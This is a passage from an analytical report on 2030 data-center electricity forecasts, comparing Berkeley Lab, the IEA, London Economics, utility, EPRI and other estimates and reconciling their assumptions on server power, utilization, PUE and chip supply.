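Estimates of idle power differ by more than the range in the table. Smith and colleagues tested only 30% of rated power, although the industry experts they consulted had suggested up to 50%. At 50%, with utilization still at 20%, the example server would average 5.5 kW on inference, 80% more than in the Reference Case. If every AI server idled at that level, US data centers would use roughly 900 TWh in 2030, above the top of Berkeley Lab's range. It is unlikely that all of them would, since the experts had mainly fast-response services in mind, but the 843 TWh is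 not an upper limit.

There is even less evidence for inference utilization. Berkeley Lab assumed 40% in 2024 and now assumes a level that rises to 20% by 2030, after several experts said that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many underused the rest of the time. No public measurements confirm either figure. The experts' reasoning is convincing for chatbots, which people use less at night, but weaker for AI agents, which the IEA notes can run continuously without anyone waiting for a reply. Companies short of chips also have a strong incentive to fill quiet hours with other work. If inference utilization were 40% and everything else stayed the same, the 2030 total would be about 750 TWh.

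IDC estimates only worldwide shipments of custom chips and uses the same number for the United States, and Berkeley Lab follows it. This treats every custom chip as if it were in the United States, which is certainly wrong, because Google rents out TPUs in places such as the Netherlands and Taiwan. Since 15% more custom chips add about 15 TWh, all of them together must account for roughly 100 TWh of the 649 TWh US total. If a quarter of them were abroad, the total would fall by about 25 TWh, or 4%. This error matters much less than the uncertainty about inference.

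### The IEA's forecast for the world

The IEA also starts from IDC's server shipments, which it checks against data from Omdia, SemiAnalysis and others. Its equation for average power is Berkeley Lab's, rearranged, and it takes server lifetimes, power levels and utilization from Shehabi and colleagues. It divides the worldwide server stock among regions using IDC's regional figures, data-center revenue and lists of planned projects. It then applies a separate PUE to each region and type of data center.

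The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its April 2025 report on AI and energy, gives 415 TWh for the world's data centers in 2024 and 945 TWh for 2030 in its central scenario, the Base Case. Electricity use by servers with accelerators grows by 30% a year, compared with 9% for conventional servers. Three other scenarios cover faster adoption of AI (Lift-Off), greater efficiency (High Efficiency), and weak demand combined with supply problems (Headwinds). A year later the IEA kept the Base Case and moved the others toward it:

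| Scenario | 2030 forecast made in 2025 | 2030 forecast made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,260 TWh | 1,008 TWh |
| Base Case | 945 TWh | 945 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 800 TWh | 868 TWh |
| Headwinds | 670 TWh | 833 TWh |

The IEA decided that physical limits would offset two reasons to raise the Base Case: the largest technology companies planned to increase their capital spending by 75% in 2026, and the number of proposed data centers was growing quickly. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines around five, and grid connections up to ten in some places. Analysts also estimated that memory production could support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA expects accelerator shipments to grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, with about 20 GW of accelerated servers added worldwide each year by then.

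These limits justify a lower Lift-Off figure, but the new range looks too narrow. It spans 175 TWh for the world, while Berkeley Lab's spans 322 TWh for the United States alone. The IEA's scenarios vary adoption, efficiency and supply, but leave out most of the uncertainty about how much power each server draws, which accounts for the largest single change in Berkeley Lab's results.

The 2026 report also projects that AI-focused data centers will use 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies about 150 TWh in 2025, well above the 93 TWh that results from applying the IEA's 50% growth rate to AI's 15% share of consumption in 2024. The 15% share probably covers only accelerated servers, whereas the newer figure covers whole facilities. Uptime Institute's estimate for generative AI looks even lower when compared with the whole-facility figure.

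### Why the two US forecasts differ

For the United States, the IEA forecasts 426 TWh in 2030, about a third less than Berkeley Lab. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments of servers and accelerators. The starting point is not the cause, since the IEA's estimate for 2024 is 183 TWh and theirs is 192 TWh. The published results allow a rough comparison of what happens after that:

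| United States, 2030 | Berkeley Lab | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity use | 649 TWh | 426 TWh |
| PUE | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| Electricity use of computing equipment | 477 TWh | 345 TWh |
| Rated power of computing equipment | about 113 GW for AI servers alone | 81 GW for all equipment |
| Average draw as a share of rated power | about 36% for AI servers | 49% |

PUE explains part of the gap. At the IEA's 1.23, Berkeley Lab's total would fall to 587 TWh, closing a little over a quarter of the difference. Berkeley Lab's own figures suggest that 1.36 is too high. Smith and colleagues estimate a PUE of 1.136 for facilities that house AI equipment. If that applied to the AI servers' 357 TWh, everything else would need a PUE of about 2.0 for the average to reach 1.36. The sensitivity cases also suggest a PUE above 1.136 for AI servers. Raising inference utilization and idle power adds about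 100 TWh at the AI servers but 133 TWh to the national total, a ratio of 1.33. The Reference Case would come to about 600 TWh with a PUE of 1.136 for AI servers and 1.6 for the rest, which is typical of the older sites the IEA describes.

The remaining gap comes from hardware, and the forecasts differ more in hardware than in electricity use. Berkeley Lab's AI servers alone have a higher combined power rating than all the computing equipment in the IEA's forecast, but Berkeley Lab assumes lower utilization, which narrows the gap in electricity use. The IEA took its operating assumptions from the 2024 report, before Berkeley Lab halved inference utilization. If Berkeley Lab had kept the old value, the two forecasts would be even further apart.

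Smith and colleagues are therefore largely right about shipments, if shipments are measured in watts. If they are counted in chips, the explanation predicts a difference in the wrong direction, because the newer forecasts Smith and colleagues used contain fewer chips than the older ones. The IEA compared its early 2025 forecast with Omdia's 2026 data and left the US total almost unchanged, so the forecast's age alone does not explain its low figure. Location probably also contributes, because the IEA places 47% of the world's computing capacity in the United States, while Berkeley Lab counts every custom chip there.

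If AI servers last five years, all 113 GW of those running in 2030 must arrive between 2026 and 2030, an average of nearly 23 GW a year for the United States alone. The IEA expects about 20 GW a year for the whole world by the end of that period, which looks low. Epoch AI's sales data, extended at recent growth rates, suggest that chips with a combined TDP of 12 GW would ship in 2026, and those would need 17 to 24 GW of critical IT power. Berkeley Lab's figure would require manufacturers to ship an average of 30 to 45 GW a year worldwide if the United States receives between half and three-quarters of the world's AI servers. That is well above the 25 GW that memory production can support through 2027.

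## London Economics, utilities and EPRI: testing forecasts against chip supply

Chip production limits how much new load utilities should expect from data centers. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) uses this limit to test the forecasts of US utilities and grid operators. The consulting firm prepared the study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that disputes the need for new gas plants in the Southeast. The study reverses the usual calculation by dividing the forecast load by the watts per chip, then compares the resulting number of chips with world production.

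### Dividing load by watts per chip

The calculation has four steps:

1. The firm added up data-center forecasts for areas with 77% of US generating capacity, using the low case where a forecaster gave a range. The total rises from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, or about 57 GW of new load.
2. It estimated the load per chip at just over 1,500 W in 2025, rising to just over 1,750 W in 2030.
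3. Dividing each year's new load by the load per chip gave an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. For world supply, it started from the 3.85 million data-center chips that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year through 2028 and 7.6% a year after that, which brings output to 7.9 million chips in 2030.

An H100's TDP reproduces the 2025 figure in the second step:

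700 W × 1.0304² ÷ 0.59 × 1.2 ≈ 1,510 W

The power per square millimeter of silicon in NVIDIA's chips had risen by 3.04% a year since 2016. The firm assumed that this growth would continue and that chips would stay the same size. It also assumed that computing uses 59% of the equipment's power, that storage and networking use the rest, and that PUE is 1.2.

Chip production from 2025 through 2030 totals about 39 million, enough for 63 GW, and meeting the US forecasts would require 90% of those chips. The United States had less than half of the world's data-center capacity in 2024, so London Economics International concluded that developers could not build everything in the forecasts.

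### Growth in chip supply

The growth rates are the weakest premise. They come from forecasts of revenue or wafer capacity for the whole semiconductor industry, which mostly makes products other than AI chips. AI chip production can grow much faster than the industry if manufacturers shift capacity to it. It also depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI counts as key components, and either can run short while wafers are plentiful.

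Berkeley Lab's shipment data show how far off the growth rates were, but the two counts cover different chips:

| | London Economics | Berkeley Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Region | World | United States, with custom chips at world totals |
| Chips | NVIDIA, AMD and Intel | All GPUs and custom chips |
| 2024 | 4.6 million | Just over 7 million |
| 2030 | 7.9 million | 19 million |

According to Smith and colleagues, GPUs made up 73% of the 2024 total, or about 5.1 million. This US figure is already higher than the one London Economics had allowed for the whole world. If GPUs have the same share in 2030, US GPU shipments will be about 14 million.

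Most of those 14 million are equivalents of NVIDIA's B300, which has two large dies where the H100 has one. London Economics kept silicon per chip constant, so each B300 should count as two of its chips, which raises the 14 million to about 25 million. The firm argued that larger chips don't affect its test because the same wafers yield fewer of them. That is correct if supply is measured in silicon, but anyone who checks the test against later shipments has to convert the chip counts first.

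The chips that Epoch AI counted as sold in 2025 have a combined thermal design power (TDP) of about 7 GW. With London Economics' own allowance for other equipment and cooling, they would add 14 GW of load. The firm had expected less than 8 GW from chips produced in 2025, and did not expect a year's production to reach about 14 GW until 2030.

Its starting point, by contrast, was too high. It treated all 8.4 million chips it counted for 2023 and 2024 as H100s or larger, which gives a combined TDP of about 6 GW. The 3.85 million shipped in 2023 probably included many smaller GPUs. Epoch AI's figure for NVIDIA's chips from 2022 through 2024, a period one year longer, is 3.6 GW.

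### The other premises

Some of the remaining premises make the utilities' forecasts look less feasible than they are, and others make them look more feasible:

| Premise | Effect on how feasible the forecasts look |
|---|---|
| World output grows at the whole industry's rate | Much less feasible |
| Supply excludes custom chips | Less feasible |
| All new load comes from AI chips | Slightly less feasible |
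| No chips retire | More feasible |
| Forecasts cover 77% of the country and use low cases | More feasible |
| Chips draw their full TDP | Depends on what utilities forecast |
| Silicon per chip stays constant | No effect if supply means silicon |

Custom chips were 27% of the accelerators in Berkeley Lab's 2024 data, so leaving them out is a substantial error. Treating all new load as AI is a smaller error, because Smith and colleagues expect the number of conventional servers to grow only from at most 27 million in 2024 to about 30 million in 2030.

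Retirements, by contrast, would lower the total substantially. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's AI chips are likely to last three to six years. If they last five, all those sold through 2025 will be retired by the end of 2030, and part of later production will only replace them. On London Economics' own counts, this would reduce the 63 GW to about 44 GW, less than the US forecasts alone require.

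The use of full TDP is harder to judge. Servers peak below their rated power, so if utilities are forecasting actual peak demand, the forecast load would require more chips than the firm calculated. If they are instead forecasting the capacity that developers request, the load would require fewer chips, because sites use only part of that capacity.

Newer supply figures bring the share below 90%. If manufacturers reach the IEA's 20 GW of new AI servers a year in 2026 and stay at that level, world production from 2025 through 2030 would support about 134 GW at a PUE of 1.2. Retiring all chips sold through 2025 would remove 24 GW, leaving 110 GW. The 57 GW would take about half of that. Scaling up the forecasts to cover the whole country gives 74 GW, or two-thirds of the 110 GW.

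A US share of two-thirds is high but possible. In one dataset of large clusters, 75% of the computing power was in the United States, and London Economics cites sales figures in which US customers' share of NVIDIA's revenue rose from 31% to 47% in two years. Chip supply therefore no longer rules out the utilities' forecasts, although meeting them would leave few chips for other countries.

CIO Dive reported on the study without a response from utilities or chipmakers, and neither group seems to have published a rebuttal since.

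### Duplicate requests and unused connections

Applications to utilities provide better evidence of inflated forecasts, independent of chips. Developers can apply to several utilities for the same project and withdraw the applications that prove slow or expensive. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* reports that the queue at one utility, AEP Ohio, fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after it imposed stricter requirements in 2025. Astrid Atkinson, who runs the grid-software company Camus Energy, estimated that utilities receive five to ten times more requests than there will be data centers. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025) finds a similar ratio in Australia, classing six of every seven megawatts requested as phantom demand.

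Utilities usually discount requests before they forecast, so these ratios do not measure the error in their forecasts. Georgia Power, for example, allows for customers who choose another utility, never finish building or use less power than they planned. The dispute is over whether such discounts are large enough. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Experts say utilities’ projected data center growth is speculative* (2026) estimates a roughly 0.2% chance of the growth that utilities in four southeastern states are planning for. A probability that small depends heavily on the model used, so it deserves less weight than AEP Ohio's experience.

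Utilities also have a financial reason to accept high forecasts. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, and if the load never arrives, its other customers usually pay. The Bulletin describes the Washington Public Power System, which began five nuclear plants because forecasters expected demand to keep growing by 7% a year. It finished one, and in 1983 announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds. Forecasts that are too low also cause problems. In August 2020, California's grid operators ordered blackouts that affected nearly half a million people, partly because demand had exceeded planning targets.

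Even data centers that open use less power than they requested. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, analyzed meter readings from 54 sites for ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. Among sites with at least 4.5 years of data, the daily peak averaged about 20% of the approved connection for the first 1,000 days and later rose to 30%. The highest peaks leveled off at 40% to 50%. Berkeley Lab's assumption that sites average half of their interconnection capacity looks high by comparison. But these sites opened before the AI boom, and only six of the 54 were large AI facilities, so AI data centers may well use more of their connections.

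### Utilities' 90 GW and analysts' 65 GW

Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) compared utilities' forecasts with those of market analysts in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies. Utilities and grid operators expected national peak demand to grow by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030, and attributed about 90 GW of that growth to data centers. Analysts' figures suggested that data centers would add no more than 65 GW. Wilson and colleagues concluded that utilities had probably overstated data-center growth by 25 GW, or about 40%.

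The 65 GW comes from the investment bank TD Cowen, which forecast it in mid-2024 from expected chip shipments. It is therefore another chip-supply test, and it predates much of the growth in AI chip sales. A separate database of projects lists about 60 GW due to open before 2030, but it may be incomplete. S&P Global (2025) expects US data-center demand to rise by 59 GW between 2026 and 2030, so the growth it forecasts from 2025 is probably more than 65 GW. The true excess may be smaller than 25 GW. Utilities' recent record is also some reason for caution, because in 2022 they expected peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, and it grew by 25 GW.

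The same forecasts contain another warning sign, an implied load factor of 96% for new demand:

1,394 TWh of new annual use ÷ (166 GW of new peak × 8,760 hours) = 96%

The Virginia utility Dominion reported a load factor of 82% for its large data centers in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80%. Wilson and colleagues suspect that some utilities assume close to 100% for large customers, which they call unrealistic. But the 96% covers all new demand, not only data centers. Electric heating adds energy use in winter without raising the summer peak, and it helps push New York's figure to 150%. An excessive load factor would also inflate forecasts of energy use, not the 90 GW of peak growth.

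### Advice to regulators

Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, summarizes a guide for regulators written with GridLab. The guide advises regulators and utilities to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth in their region. The demand for computing and its future efficiency are uncertain, and duplicate requests may inflate the totals. The guide also warns against repeating striking claims about computing's energy use before checking them independently, because analysts have overestimated that use for decades.

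The advice to check assumptions is sound whether forecasts are too high or too low. Past overestimates are a weaker reason to discount today's forecasts, because several recent forecasts have been too low. These include the IEA's figure for AI in 2026, and EPRI has since raised its 2030 forecast by about 60%.

### EPRI's count of projects

EPRI's new forecast appears in Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), *Powering Intelligence 2026*. The researchers collected state-level data on data centers in operation, under construction and in planning, then varied the share that would be running by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the assumptions:

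| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

These shares correspond to roughly 380 to 790 TWh, though Smith and colleagues quote the range as 390 to 800 TWh. EPRI does not describe chip counts or watts per chip as inputs. It mentions the hardware production outlook only as a reason to treat today's announcements as a useful guide to 2030. Chip ratings may still affect the forecast indirectly, because developers presumably use them to decide how many megawatts to announce.

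EPRI also converts capacity into energy. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on the same study, gives 56 to 132 GW of IT capacity for 2030. In the low scenario, annual energy use, including cooling, is 77% of what the IT capacity would use at constant full power. In the high scenario it is 68%, perhaps because more of the sites are new and still filling up. Blanford and colleagues therefore treat announced capacity as a sign of what developers are planning, not as a forecast of peak load.

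### Forecasts for 2030 in common units

In the Texas study, the forecast for 2035 differs by a factor of about four depending on which quantity is used. Rosenberg and colleagues forecast 48 GW of installed data-center capacity in the ERCOT region. They expect the same data centers to draw 14.1 GW when demand on the grid is highest and to use 107 TWh over the year, an average of 12.2 GW.

National forecasts mix quantities in the same way. The last column of this table converts each one to average US power draw:

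| Forecast | Published figure for 2030 | Method | Average US draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025, kept in 2026 | World: 945 TWh a year, including 426 TWh in the US | Server shipments | 49 GW |
| S&P Global, October 2025 | US: 134.4 GW of demand, without most company-owned sites | Market forecast | About 61 GW |
| EPRI, February 2026 | US: 380–790 TWh a year, including cryptocurrency mining | Announced projects | 43–90 GW |
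| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | US: 649 TWh a year (521–843), or 148 GW of interconnection capacity | Chip and server shipments | 74 GW (59–96) |
| Utilities, compiled November 2025 | US: 90 GW of peak growth from 2025 | Customer requests and planning assumptions | About 99 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | US: 100 GW of capacity for AI alone | Extended trend | 36–80 GW for AI alone |

Some of these conversions are rough. S&P Global's figure for 2026 is 75.8 GW, and Berkeley Lab's growth rates imply an average draw of 34.5 GW that year, or 46% as much. The table applies the same ratio to 2030. For the utilities, it adds 80% of the 90 GW to the 27 GW that Berkeley Lab's figures imply for 2025. The low end of Epoch AI's range uses Berkeley Lab's average of 36% of rated power, and the high end uses SemiAnalysis's 80% load factor.

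In the same units, the central US forecasts of the IEA, S&P Global, EPRI and Berkeley Lab range from 49 to 74 GW, a factor of 1.5, with EPRI's medium scenario at about 66 GW. A reader who treated every national total as constant power draw would see a threefold range, from 49 GW for the IEA to 148 GW for Berkeley Lab's interconnection capacity.

Berkeley Lab forecasts higher data-center electricity use than EPRI's medium scenario, but a smaller share of the US total (11.8% versus 13%). The shares differ this way because Berkeley Lab uses a forecast of about 5,500 TWh for the whole country, whereas EPRI's figures imply 4,200 to 4,650 TWh.

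Differences in scope account for a little more of the spread. EPRI includes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab excludes. Mining used an estimated 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity in early 2024, or about 25 to 95 TWh a year. Most of the remaining gap between the IEA and Berkeley Lab comes from the difference in hardware.

EPRI and Berkeley Lab give ranges of similar width, but EPRI varies the number of projects that developers complete, while Berkeley Lab varies chip shipments, server lifetimes and how servers run. Neither range includes all of these uncertainties, so the real range is wider than both. Their overlap is still useful evidence because EPRI starts from building projects and Berkeley Lab starts from chips, though both forecasts reflect the plans of the same few companies.

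The utilities' 99 GW is above the top of both ranges, but it depends on the 80% load factor. If the 90 GW is closer to requested capacity than to actual peak demand, and sites use half of it on average, the result falls to 72 GW, almost the same as Berkeley Lab's central forecast.
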